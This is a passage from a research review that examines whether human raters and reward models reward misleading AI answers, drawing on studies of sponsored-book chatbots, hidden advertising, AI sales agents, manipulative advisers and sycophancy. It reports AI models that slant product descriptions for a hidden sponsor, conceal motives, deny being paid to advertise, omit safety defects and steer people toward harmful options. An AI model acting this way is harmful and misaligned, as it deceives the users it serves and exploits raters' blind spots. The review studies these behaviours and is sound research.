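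The label made little difference. The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with it, a gap that could be due to chance. Most people would apparently have made the same choice if they had known about the sponsorship. But only 39.9% of those shown the label reported any bias, so some may not have taken it in, and others may have read it without thinking that it affected the chatbot's advice.

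The concealed condition is easy to misread because the ordinary persuasion condition was also undisclosed. The instruction to be subtle mainly made the model push less hard, and the model's choice of tactics and wording accounted for over 90% of the gap between the two conditions. Hiding the sales effort therefore made persuasion about 20 points less effective, but people were hardly more likely to report bias than in the neutral chat, and the small difference could be due to chance.

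In the ordinary persuasion condition, about 80% of the books that participants named as promoted were sponsored, but more than three quarters of participants noticed no bias. With a score of zero for everyone who reported no bias, average accuracy was 17.9% in the persuasion condition, 35.1% with the label and 9.5% with concealment.

### Choices moved and ratings did not

People rated the persuading chatbot and the neutral one the same, at 4.16 out of 5. They liked both better than the search page, so the higher rating came from having a chatbot, not from persuasion. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two chatbots runs from about −0.13 to 0.13. If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, that range means a random rating of the persuading chatbot would beat a random rating of the neutral one between 46% and 54% of the time. Participants in the two conditions were also about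 equally satisfied and about equally confident that their book was a good fit.

A developer would have had almost no reason to prefer the persuading chatbot if they trained on these ratings, but a very strong reason if they trained on sales of sponsored books.

The ratings are weak evidence that people may give a small reward to a seller that hides its motive. The model used nearly the same tactics with and without the label, so the main difference was what participants knew. The unlabelled chatbot scored 0.13 higher for overall experience, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The two groups also took part in separate rounds, in January and February 2026.

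After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar. People whose chatbot had tried to persuade them kept their book at least as often as the others, which Salvi and colleagues interpret as a sign that they really wanted it. That seems too strong, because most people in every condition took the dollar, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. The researchers also chose the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse on average than the alternatives, and people had less reason to regret being steered than someone steered towards a laptop with a poor battery.

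The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. Most people still kept their book, but in the persuasion condition 17% of those who had kept it the first time (26 of roughly 152) now took the dollar, compared with 8% in the search condition and 11% in the neutral chat. Among those who had seen the labels, 15% switched, even though the labels had already shown which books were sponsored. They may have learned only from the debriefing that the chatbot had been trying to influence them.

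### How the chatbots sold

The persuading chatbots rarely needed to lie about the books. Salvi and colleagues had three AI models label the tactics in each book description and counted a tactic only when all three agreed. Claims that contradicted the catalogue, such as an inflated rating or an invented award, were only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for others. Praise that the catalogue could neither confirm nor contradict was 43 points more common. Some of that praise may have been false, so the 3-point figure probably understates how much more often the chatbots made things up about sponsored books.

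The models mostly treated the books unequally. They tied sponsored books to the reader's tastes and gave each about 67 more words than the other books. They attached warnings and reservations to the other books far more often, or described them so flatly that they sounded unappealing. Conversations with more of this discouragement were more likely to end with the reader choosing a sponsored book. Discouragement predicted that choice better than any kind of praise did, but this is only a correlation because the models chose their own tactics.

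This is deceptive persuasion through one-sided presentation. The model's reservations depended on who was paying, but a reader would take them as an opinion of the book. It would pass most fact-checks, since "this one starts slowly" may be true of a book that the model would have praised if it had been sponsored.

The study therefore shows that an AI with a hidden motive can steer people by slanting its descriptions. It provides little evidence about outright false product claims, which were too rare to test separately. eBay had awarded a research grant to one of its three authors, but the money did not arrive during the work and eBay had no role in the study.

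### Advertisements inside answers

Unlike the book chatbots, which existed to recommend products, a general assistant that carries advertising may slip a product into an answer about something else. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that could do this and had 179 people use it for tasks such as planning meals, writing a story or drafting a cover letter. One group saw no advertisements, one saw unlabelled advertisements, and one saw advertisements with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer. In each group, about half used GPT-4o and half used the weaker GPT-3.5.

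Participants rated the chatbot before the researchers mentioned advertising. Those using GPT-4o found it more credible and helpful with unlabelled advertisements than with none. They rated it lower on every quality when the advertisements were labelled than when they were unlabelled, but still found it more credible and helpful than with no advertisements. Ratings of GPT-3.5 didn't follow this pattern, perhaps because it worked the products in more clumsily. Each combination of model and advertising had only about 30 people, so these differences are uncertain.

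The ratings may have been higher partly because people mistook advertisements for evidence. Some participants took the product links for references and thought the chatbot was drawing on credible sources. Anthropic's crowdworkers had similarly preferred answers with links, even when the links didn't work. If that explains the ratings, participants were rewarding what looked like sourcing, without knowing it was paid promotion.

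About half of the people in the labelled groups never noticed the label, and only four clicked on it. More people asked the chatbot about the advertising. When one participant asked whether it was being paid to advertise, it said no, and the participant later said it had misled them with a "technically true thing". Another participant found that the chatbot had written a sentence into their cover letter about using Canva, a design tool, to make classroom materials. The chatbot concealed the motive in the first case and probably made up a detail about the user to fit in an advertisement in the second, but it didn't make a false claim about a product in either.

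Participants' opinions changed once the survey asked about advertising directly. Many called it manipulative or intrusive, and some who discovered the label felt tricked. As with the conspiracy models, people gave the favourable ratings before they knew what the model was doing.

Unlike the GPT-4o users, an AI judge preferred answers without advertisements. The researchers ran a smaller version of GPT-4o on a standard set of test conversations, and GPT-4o, acting as judge, scored the answers with advertisements lower in every category. This suggests that AI judges may not share people's preference for answers with advertisements. However, the test tasks differed from the users' tasks and included mathematics and coding, where a product recommendation is harder to justify.

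### AI summaries of reviews

A model can also make people more willing to buy without being told to sell. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. People said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time after reading positive AI summaries, compared with 52.3% after reading original reviews.

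The sample is small. With 35 people in each group and one answer per person, the margin of error on the 31-point gap would be about 21 points either way. The percentages imply that people judged more than one product each, which would narrow the margin, but only somewhat, because answers from the same person aren't independent. Live Science also doesn't make clear whether the 52.3% covers only the originals of the positive summaries. If it includes negative reviews, the comparison is unfair. Participants said what they would buy but didn't spend any money.

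The evidence is mixed for the obvious explanation, that the summaries made the products sound better than the reviews did. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, a July 2025 version of the underlying paper written before the buying experiment, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues measured how often summaries changed the tone of 1,000 Amazon reviews. Three of the four models changed it about 15% of the time, and the fourth changed it 34.5% of the time. The most common change was from positive to neutral. Overall, the first three models made reviews more positive about as often as more negative, while the fourth mostly toned down praise.

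So AI summaries don't generally flatter products, at least with these models, which were small or old even then. Summaries might instead sell because they are short and clear, or because they drop the details that make a buyer hesitate. Alessa and colleagues found that summaries matched the beginning of a review slightly more closely than the middle or the end, so a review that opens with praise and ends with a complaint could lose some of the complaint. In one case, though, a reviewer began by calling a tablet "fun" and ended by returning it, and the summary kept the return and was more negative than the original.

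Whatever the cause, this is closer to error than to deception. Nobody had asked the models to sell anything, and their changes of tone didn't consistently favour a sale. The headline 60% hallucination rate doesn't show that the summaries lied about products either, because in the July version the researchers measured hallucination by asking models whether news reports were true.

### Sales to real customers

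Two papers from late 2026 draw on real commercial conversations. Benjamin Tannenbaum, the founder and chief executive of AISO Boost, which makes a sales agent called Javo, wrote both. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), the more substantial paper, tested Javo on 100 websites that sold products ranging from sofas to hotel rooms. Between May and September 2026, the trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to see no agent, Javo, or an agent that ran on GPT-5.2 with the same interface, tools and rules. On 20 of the sites, some visitors got the usual human staff instead.

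Among visitors who used the chat, Javo's rate of sales, bookings and enquiries was 21.6% higher than the GPT-5.2 agent's. Auditors who didn't know which agent they were reading found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages and 0.56% of the other agent's. An AI can evidently sell better without becoming less accurate.

This doesn't show that honesty caused the extra sales, because the agents differed in other ways. Javo had trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. It asked about customers' needs before recommending anything in 82% of conversations, compared with 61% for the GPT-5.2 agent, and resolved an objection in 60%, compared with 39%. Both agents also had to follow rules against false scarcity, invented reviews and made-up discounts, and a filter checked their prices and offers. The comparison didn't include a deceptive agent, so it can't show whether customers reward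 or punish deception.

In tests with simulated customers, a version of Javo trained without examples of the rules scored 7.13 out of 10 on a sales benchmark, compared with 7.01 for the full version, a difference within the margin of error. On a separate test of following a shop's policies, the version without the examples got 58% of tasks right and the full version got 73%. Removing the honesty training seems to have increased sales very little, at least with simulated customers.

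Real customers bought at almost the same rate from Javo and the human staff (11.26% and 11.20% of conversations) and gave them nearly identical satisfaction scores (4.42 and 4.43 out of 5). Visitors assigned to Javo returned 4.0% of orders, compared with 4.1% for visitors with no agent, and complained slightly less. Returns are especially useful evidence because customers make them after receiving the product.

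The result calls for caution because Tannenbaum has a stake in it and does not claim that the study was registered or its statistics independently reviewed. The figures also imply that the GPT-5.2 agent earned roughly 6% less per visitor than no agent, since Javo earned 10.0% more than no agent and 16.9% more than the GPT-5.2 agent. That could be chance, or the chat may have put some customers off, but it would be surprising for a capable model with access to the catalogue.

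Both agents told visitors that they were AI. Tannenbaum cites a 2019 field experiment on loan renewals in which telling customers before the conversation that they would be talking to an AI cut purchases by nearly 80%. The "Sponsored" label on the books had no comparable effect, but it disclosed the seller's motive rather than its identity, and people have had years to get used to chatbots since 2019. Still, the older result shows that a seller can sometimes gain a great deal by hiding a fact about itself rather than about the product.

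The second paper, *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026), looks at how ordinary assistants answer people who want to buy something. Of the first replies to 279 purchase requests that people had sent to older GPT models, 63 contained a phrase such as "recommend" or "best option", and none contained a phrase that pushed for a transaction, such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". These phrase counts don't measure whether the advice was accurate, whether anyone bought anything or whether anyone liked the answer.

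A small pilot in the same paper is more relevant to deception. GPT-5-nano answered customers' questions about five invented products, once as a truthful general assistant and once as a responsible sales representative, with the same product facts each time. As a sales representative, the model offered to do things it couldn't do, such as ship a cable, in four of the five cases, compared with two as a general assistant. It clearly picked the right product in three cases in both roles. When one customer worried about outgrowing an office after six months, the sales representative recommended a 24-month contract because the monthly price was lower.

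Five cases are far too few to estimate how often this happens, and no customer read or rated the replies. Still, the pilot suggests that telling an AI to sell can produce misleading offers even when it is also told to act responsibly. Tannenbaum also cites Farmer and Harding, who found that open signs of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for products an AI recommends. That would give a seller a reason to hide its motive even when everything it says about the product is true.

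### A simulated helmet sale

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) varied how honest an AI seller was about the same product, but the buyer was also a language model and no human judged the result. The seller was given a list of the product's benefits and drawbacks. The buyer had heard a rumour about one of the drawbacks and asked about it over three rounds. Two AI judges then scored the conversation from 1 to 10. The honesty judge compared the seller's statements with the facts, while the sales judge scored the product based only on what the seller had said.

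The researchers wrote 20 personalities for the seller, ranging from one that would sell at all costs to one that valued long-term relationships with customers. More honest sellers tended to get lower sales scores. The researchers then made the seller more honest by adjusting its internal activity as it wrote, along a direction they had found to separate lying from telling the truth. This usually lowered sales scores too, but by less than changing the personality to make the seller equally honest.

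The scoring partly creates the trade-off. A judge who knows only what the seller has said will naturally think less of a product once the seller admits a defect. The judge can't be disappointed by the product later and, much like an annotator who doesn't check claims, has no other source that would expose a false one. Real buyers can read reviews, walk away or ask for a refund.

The researchers' one full example goes the other way. The product is a cycling helmet that causes severe allergic reactions in over 5% of users and has a fastener that fails more than 30% of the time. The buyer has sensitive skin. The unadjusted seller first says that only a tiny fraction of people have problems, then admits under questioning that the reactions can be life-threatening. It scores 4 for honesty and 3 for sales. The adjusted seller warns of severe reactions in its first answer and scores 7 for honesty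 and 4 for sales. Reassuring a customer and then retracting the reassurance may be worse for sales than giving a prompt warning.

The adjusted seller is also less honest than its score suggests. It never says that the reactions can put people in hospital, though the other seller eventually does. Both pitches are deceptive by omission because neither mentions the fastener, and a cyclist would surely want to know that the strap may not hold. The buyer never asked about the strap. The honesty judge had the full list of drawbacks but still gave the second pitch a 7.

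### Honest and deceptive pitches for the same product

| Study | What differed | Honest and deceptive pitch for the same product? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Neutral or slanted descriptions; motive hidden or disclosed | Partly: same catalogue, but no honest sales pitch | Choice of book, book or cash, ratings |
| Tang and colleagues | No advertisements, hidden ones or labelled ones | No: only disclosure of the motive | Ratings |
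| Live Science | Original reviews or AI summaries | No: nobody set out to mislead | Stated intention to buy |
| Tannenbaum, field trial | Two AI agents, human staff or no agent | No: both agents followed honesty rules | Purchases, satisfaction, returns, complaints |
| Tannenbaum, pilot | General or sales instructions | No: both instructions asked for responsible conduct | The author's own coding |
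| Huan and colleagues | How honest the seller was | Yes, in degree | Scores from AI judges |

Only the study with a simulated buyer deliberately varied how truthful a seller was about a product. The book experiment has the best human evidence because it measured choices and ratings in the same people. Its slanted pitch changed their choices a great deal but their ratings hardly at all. However, the experiment compared that pitch with neutral descriptions, so an honest chatbot that tried just as hard to sell might have done as well or better.

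A version of the book experiment could settle this if the promoted book had a real flaw, such as being an abridged edition. One chatbot would recommend it warmly and mention the abridgement, another would recommend it just as warmly but not mention the abridgement, and a third would call it the full text. Participants would rate the chatbot and choose between the book and cash, then do both again after learning that the book is abridged.

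## Judgements of AI that gives advice

People who take bad advice may never find out that it was bad, whereas a buyer usually finds out sooner or later that a book is abridged or that a laptop's battery is poor. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary and career advice can take a long time to appear, and that a job application can fail for many reasons besides the advice. Historical, political and personal questions may never get a definite answer. Ratings of advice therefore mostly reflect how good it seemed at the time.

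People are also less wary of advisers than of sellers. If the shopper who travels for work leaves the store's website and asks a general assistant which laptop to buy, they will probably assume it is looking for the best laptop for them. A reply that doesn't mention the battery could therefore mislead them more than the same reply from the store. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, argue that people know advertisers want to sell and trust their claims less, but tend to see an AI's recommendations as unbiased.

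Trust in an AI adviser seems to start high. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it on the first question, while advisers who were fellow participants persuaded 50%. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long, so fuller arguments may explain part of the gap.

### A cheerful financial adviser

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested whether people can tell good investment advice from bad. Each participant played an investor described in a short profile, such as a cautious saver who wants regular dividends. An AI adviser running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by 2025 standards, asked about the investor's preferences and then discussed four stocks. Participants ranked the stocks and rated the adviser. A financial expert had already scored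 how well each stock suited each investor, so the researchers could judge the advice by how closely participants' rankings matched the expert's.

In one comparison, 31 people tried two advisers, one extroverted and agreeable, the other reserved, conscientious and prone to worry. Participants' rankings correlated with the expert's at 0.12 after they talked to the extroverted adviser and at 0.26 after the conscientious one, where 1 would be a perfect match. But participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser when choosing stocks (5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.89).

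The paper also concludes that people trusted the extroverted adviser more, but this is less certain. Across all participants, the two advisers scored about the same for emotional trust, meaning how comfortable people felt relying on them. The extroverted adviser scored higher (5.24, compared with 4.71) only among people whose preferences both advisers had understood reasonably well. The averages imply that this group had just 17 people, and the result was one of 14 comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference in advice quality is uncertain too. Swapping two neighbouring stocks in an otherwise perfect ranking of four lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, which is more than the gap between the advisers.

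In a second comparison, with 29 other people, one adviser had notes on the investor's preferences and the other did not. When the notes were mostly right, participants' rankings of the stocks had a correlation of 0.48 with the expert's, compared with 0.11 without notes. When the notes were mostly wrong, the correlation was −0.23, so the advice tended to lead people away from suitable stocks. But participants rated the two advisers about equally on six of seven questions, and even those who had received the better advice rated the two similarly.

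The extroverted adviser gave poor advice but was not deceptive. Nobody had told it to favour any stock, and it gained nothing if people chose badly. But Takayanagi and colleagues found that it emphasised an investment's attractions and overlooked serious drawbacks, much as the silent reply did with the laptop. Several participants called it clear, assertive and cheerful, and found the conscientious adviser less confident. If raters generally reward warmth and confidence, they will reward an adviser with those traits that leaves out drawbacks, whether or not it has a motive for leaving them out.

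### Advisers with a hidden goal

Sabour and colleagues gave some advisers such a reason. Their 233 participants read requests from an imaginary user, each with four options, and rated the options before and after a conversation with GPT-4o. About half considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss supplement, and the others considered emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. In each set, one option was the best and the other three were harmful in some way.

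A neutral agent tried to help the user. A manipulative agent had a hidden target among the options. Under its prompt, it would earn 100 points if the user chose the target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. A third agent had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics, such as guilt and false urgency. When the user was choosing a fitness tracker, the best option cost $140 and had 6,500 reviews. The hidden target cost $130, had no reviews and was available only by pre-order from its maker's website.

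| | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases** | | | |
| Switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Found the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Soundness (1 to 10) | 7.58 | 7.45 | 6.71 |
| Mentioned signs of influence | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| **Emotional problems** | | | |
| Switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
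| Found the agent helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
| Soundness (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.76 | 6.63 |
| Mentioned signs of influence | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful purchases (35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the agent that had a hidden goal), but the figures above match the paper's statistical tests.

The hidden goal more than doubled harmful choices about purchases and more than tripled them for emotional problems, while ratings changed much less. The agents didn't differ significantly in how sound, informative or personalised people found them. But with about 40 people in each group, the study may have been too small to detect a difference of around a point.

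The list of tactics hardly changed how often people switched to a harmful option, but the agent with the list got the lowest ratings on every measure. The only statistically significant difference in ratings was that people found this agent less helpful than the neutral one on purchases. If the pattern is real, training on such ratings would discourage obvious manipulation but do little about the hidden goal behind it.

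Of the 38 people who discussed purchases with the agent that had the tactics, 11 mentioned signs of influence without being asked. The agents didn't differ detectably when participants discussed emotional problems. This may be because participants could compare a recommended tracker with the prices and reviews in front of them, but had nothing similar for judging advice about a friend.

The agent with the tactics invented information in only about 4% of its messages about purchases and 2% of those about emotional problems. More often, it linked the target option to pleasant feelings or drew attention away from its drawbacks. As with the sponsored books, a rater who only checked facts would have caught little of this. However, the choices were hypothetical, and someone spending their own money might have examined a tracker with no reviews more carefully.

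### Noticing that an adviser is wrong

The experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which right and wrong advisers agreed with participants equally often, give better evidence that raters can notice misleading advice. Without feedback, participants followed both kinds of adviser about equally often, but those who learned the answers followed the more accurate adviser much more often than the less accurate one. In the third experiment, some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. An adviser that had always been right changed 67% of these participants' final answers, and one that had always been wrong changed 21%. In the fourth, GPT-5 changed 90% of final answers if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time.

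Ratings of deception followed a similar pattern. Participants rated how likely it was that the adviser had instructions to argue for an incorrect answer. In the first experiment, where participants learned the answers, the average rating was 4.2 out of 7 for advisers that were always right, 4.9 for those that were right half the time and 5.9 for those that were always wrong. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 scored 3.5 if it had always been right and 4.8 if it had been right half the time. Among people who never learned the answers, only those in the third experiment rated the adviser that was wrong as more deceptive.

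Participants seem to have recognised wrong advisers by their arguments. Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line statement of the answer, and without feedback they rated right and wrong advisers much the same. The result was different for conversations without feedback. On the first four questions, when the AI disagreed with participants, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. With the one-line statements, the figures were 25% and 32%. Explaining a false answer evidently exposed some of its weaknesses, at least to people who had felt sure of their own answer. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

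The results are also somewhat relevant to choosing annotators. In the first three experiments, people who said they liked to think hard were somewhat harder to persuade, but people who reported more study of physics, logic or probability were not.

Annotators might not notice deception as well as these participants did. The consent form warned participants that the study involved some deception, and the survey asked them directly about deception. This probably made them more suspicious, since participants in the first experiment rated even the adviser that was always right above the midpoint for deception. Annotators who are only asked which answer is better get no such prompt. Their overall preferences might not reflect suspicion at all, since participants in the third experiment who got no feedback liked the wrong adviser about as much as the right one.

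### What makes advice seem manipulative

People may also judge manipulation partly by whether an adviser agrees with them. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and others had no discussion. Advisers who seemed more sycophantic also seemed less manipulative, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both AI and human advisers. Perceived sycophancy meant that the adviser agreed with the person's initial plan and reassured them about it. This is broader than agreeing with someone who is factually wrong, since there was no correct amount to donate.

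A correlation of this size accounts for about 16% of the variation in ratings of manipulation, and it could arise without agreement hiding any manipulation. An adviser who supports your plan isn't changing your mind, so rating it as less manipulative may be accurate. People who liked their adviser may also have rated it favourably on everything. Neither adviser had instructions to push people towards a particular choice, so the study can't show whether agreement would hide real manipulation.

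Participants rated the AI as more sycophantic than the human advisers, and an analysis of the conversations found that it affirmed people's plans 87% of the time, compared with 47% for the humans. Participants still found the AI much more trustworthy. If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen trust rating of the AI would be higher than one of a human adviser about 74% of the time.

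The AI's agreeableness seems to have shaped its recommendations. When Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the decision alone, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. The amounts it suggested in conversation averaged £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. Despite the large difference in trust, people donated similar amounts whether they had talked to the AI, a person or nobody.

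People can also find advice misleading because of its style. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) asked 285 American adults to rate advice on personal-finance problems. Each piece of advice was written in three styles: neutral and analytical like an AI assistant's, structured like a financial planner's, and chatty like a post on an online forum. The facts, figures, recommendation and main reasoning were the same in all three.

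Raters thought the AI style was more likely than the planner style (by 0.30 standard deviations) or the forum style (by 0.26) to mislead someone with limited financial knowledge. These differences also appeared when the advice had no label, so labels can't explain them. Raters thought the AI style acknowledged risks more than the forum style did, so its caveats don't seem to have made it look less misleading.

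One possible reason is that raters found the AI style the hardest to read. They may have taken "mislead" to include the risk that a beginner would misunderstand the advice, which is a reasonable concern but not deception. The study can't test this because the styles differed in too many ways. Either way, even when raters are asked directly whether an answer is misleading, their scores may not reflect its content. Kapadia and colleagues also found that labelling AI-style advice as a planner's raised its overall quality rating by nearly half a standard deviation, compared with leaving it unlabelled.

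### Advice that takes the user's side

The clearest case of people preferring questionable advice involves personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they are in the wrong. Other Reddit users had voted that each poster was at fault, but 11 AI models told the poster they were not at fault in 51% of cases on average. Maier and colleagues object that Reddit users tend to be argumentative, which would exaggerate the contrast between AI and people, but their own experiment avoided that problem and still found the AI far more affirming.

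Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either endorsed their actions or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

| Difference between sycophantic and other advice (7-point scales) | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
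|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +9% | +9% |

In both experiments, people also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to return to it. The confidence interval for the second experiment implies a gap in quality of about a third of a standard deviation, roughly as large as the misleading model's lead in argument strength in the first conspiracy study. As in that study, each person saw only one kind of advice. Cheng and colleagues published an expanded version in *Science* in 2026, with three experiments and 2,405 participants in all.

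It is easier to tell whether the advice was misleading in the first experiment than in the second. In the imagined disputes, the reply told people they were right when most outsiders thought they were wrong. In the real conflicts, the model heard only one side and nobody established who was at fault, so some of the reassurance may have been deserved. But the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which may be why people became less willing to apologise or make amends. This omission resembles the silence about the battery, except that someone in the middle of an argument may welcome it.

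### When raters penalise misleading advice

The differences between the studies that seem to matter most are whether the adviser took the rater's side and whether the rater could check the advice.

| Study | Did the worse adviser agree with people more? | Could raters check the advice? | Ratings of the worse adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, with feedback | No | Yes | Clearly lower |
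| Jones and colleagues, without feedback | No | Partly, from their own knowledge | Lower on some questions in each experiment |
| Sabour and colleagues, purchases | Probably not | Partly, from prices and reviews | Somewhat lower, mostly not significantly |
| Sabour and colleagues, emotional problems | Probably not | Hardly | No clear difference |
| Takayanagi and colleagues, personalities | Unclear | Hardly | Similar, but more willingness to use it |
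| Cheng and colleagues | Yes | Hardly | Higher |
| Costello and colleagues, first study | Yes, on average | Hardly | Higher |

Raters clearly penalised bad advisers when they could see that the advice was wrong. They gave misleading advisers clearly higher ratings when those advisers took their side. When raters couldn't see that the advice was wrong and the adviser didn't take their side, ratings changed little, as with the sponsored books. Sabour's manipulative agents mostly had to argue against people's first impressions, since participants had initially rated the best option a little above the hidden target. The agents still got acceptable ratings, so misleading advice doesn't need to agree with people to avoid a penalty.

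The extroverted financial adviser is a less clear case. People were more willing to use it, but the study doesn't report whether it agreed with them more. It may have, since its prompt asked for an agreeable personality, or people may simply have liked its cheerfulness.

The type of deception could also explain part of the pattern. The AI advisers in the experiments by Jones and colleagues made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which they argued for a wrong answer, often about physics or probability, where a bad argument can contradict itself. Telling someone that they handled a quarrel well involves no such argument. But false statements alone don't lower ratings, because the conspiracy models made many of them and people who knew little about the subject still rated those models well.

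Using annotators with no part in the dispute might not be enough to solve this problem. Participants in the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues had no dispute of their own, but they were imagining themselves as the person asking, and they rated the sycophantic replies higher. The Reddit users who judged the original posts were also outsiders, but they were deciding who was wrong, and they had found the posters at fault. Annotators who try to work out what a user wanted, as OpenAI's contractors did, may judge more like the participants than like the Reddit users.

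## Features of an answer that sway raters

Taking the user's side is one of several ways a misleading answer can win approval. An honest shopping assistant has to mention that a laptop's battery lasts only four hours, admit when it doesn't know a figure, and disagree with a shopper who has a fact wrong. A deceptive assistant can skip all this, so it can sound more confident, agree more often and offer more impressive detail. If raters like those features and don't notice the deception, they will rate deceptive answers higher, even though nobody prefers to be deceived.

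A feature that raters like gives deceptive answers an advantage only if honest answers sometimes can't have it. Bullet points, for example, give deceptive answers no advantage, because honest answers can use them just as easily.

Answers with a feature raters like may also be better in other ways, so the best evidence comes from experiments that change one feature and keep the content the same.

### Confidence in deceptive answers

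In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had language models rate how likely each of their own answers was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it if challenged. The researchers call the second rating "commitment". Student annotators then read pairs of answers to the same prompt and chose the one more likely to influence their thinking or decision. They chose the answer with higher commitment in 37 of 47 comparisons (reported as 78%).

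Both answers in every pair were deceptive, so the result concerns confidence and can't show whether people prefer deception to honesty. It is also uncertain, with only 15 annotators and a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 89%. The annotators chose the more influential answer, so their choices are closer to a measure of persuasion than of quality.

In a separate task with 231 answers, commitment correlated only loosely (0.32) with annotators' ratings of how confident the answer sounded, accounting for about 10% of the variation. One answer in each pair came from the standard Qwen3-32B model and the other from a copy the researchers had trained on unethical choices, so the answers may have differed in content as well as tone. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't isolate the effect of commitment.

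Deceptive answers also weren't more confident by default. On a set of ethical dilemmas, Qwen's ordinary answers had an average commitment of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers told it to give a false answer that appeared honest, the average fell to 0.44. When they also told it to express maximum certainty, the average rose to 0.85, though the model still rated those answers as very unlikely to be correct. Some of that rise came from the model following the instruction, which asked for high confidence ratings. But it suggests that a deceptive model can express as much confidence as an honest one, and training on raters' choices could push it to do so.

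### Hedging

Older studies suggest that people penalise doubt more than they reward emphatic certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people the opening words of an AI's answers to obscure questions about capital cities. Participants decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up later. They relied on nearly 90% of answers that opened with an expression of certainty and nearly 90% of plain statements, but only about 10% of answers that opened with a hedge such as "I think it's". Participants never saw the full answers, so the content can't explain the difference.

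Zhou and colleagues found a much weaker version of this pattern in public preference datasets. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers that annotators rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%, compared with 2.72%). A deceptive answer therefore gains little from expressing certainty and can do well just by leaving out hedges.

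A reward model trained on these datasets gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain statements and hedges would mean that raters choose the plain statement over 99% of the time, far more often than they did in the data. The test probably exaggerates the bias, because the researchers scored openings with no answer attached, and reward models normally score complete answers.

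In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in an assertive or a cautious tone. Separate groups of crowdworkers then scored quality, marked errors and rated assertiveness. Quality scores and assertiveness ratings had a correlation of 0.68, though this could be partly because good answers tend to sound assertive.

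The researchers' own error checks are better evidence of bias. Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers checked only a sample, and they knew what they were testing.

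More recent work has varied the hedge but kept the answer the same. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had models justify answers in low-, medium- and high-confidence language. People thought an answer was less likely to be right when the justification expressed more doubt. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers to test five reward models, most of them among the best publicly available. All five scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. When the researchers added the hedge only to the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

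The bias is therefore well established in reward models. In these experiments, hedges reduced people's trust and reliance, but participants never had to choose between hedged and unhedged versions of the same answer.

Raters have some reason to distrust hedged answers. In tests reported in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models were wrong in 64% of their hedged answers and 40% of their unhedged ones, so a rater with no other information should favour the unhedged answer. But 75% of the wrong answers had no hedge, so a rater who relied on hedges to spot errors would miss most of them.

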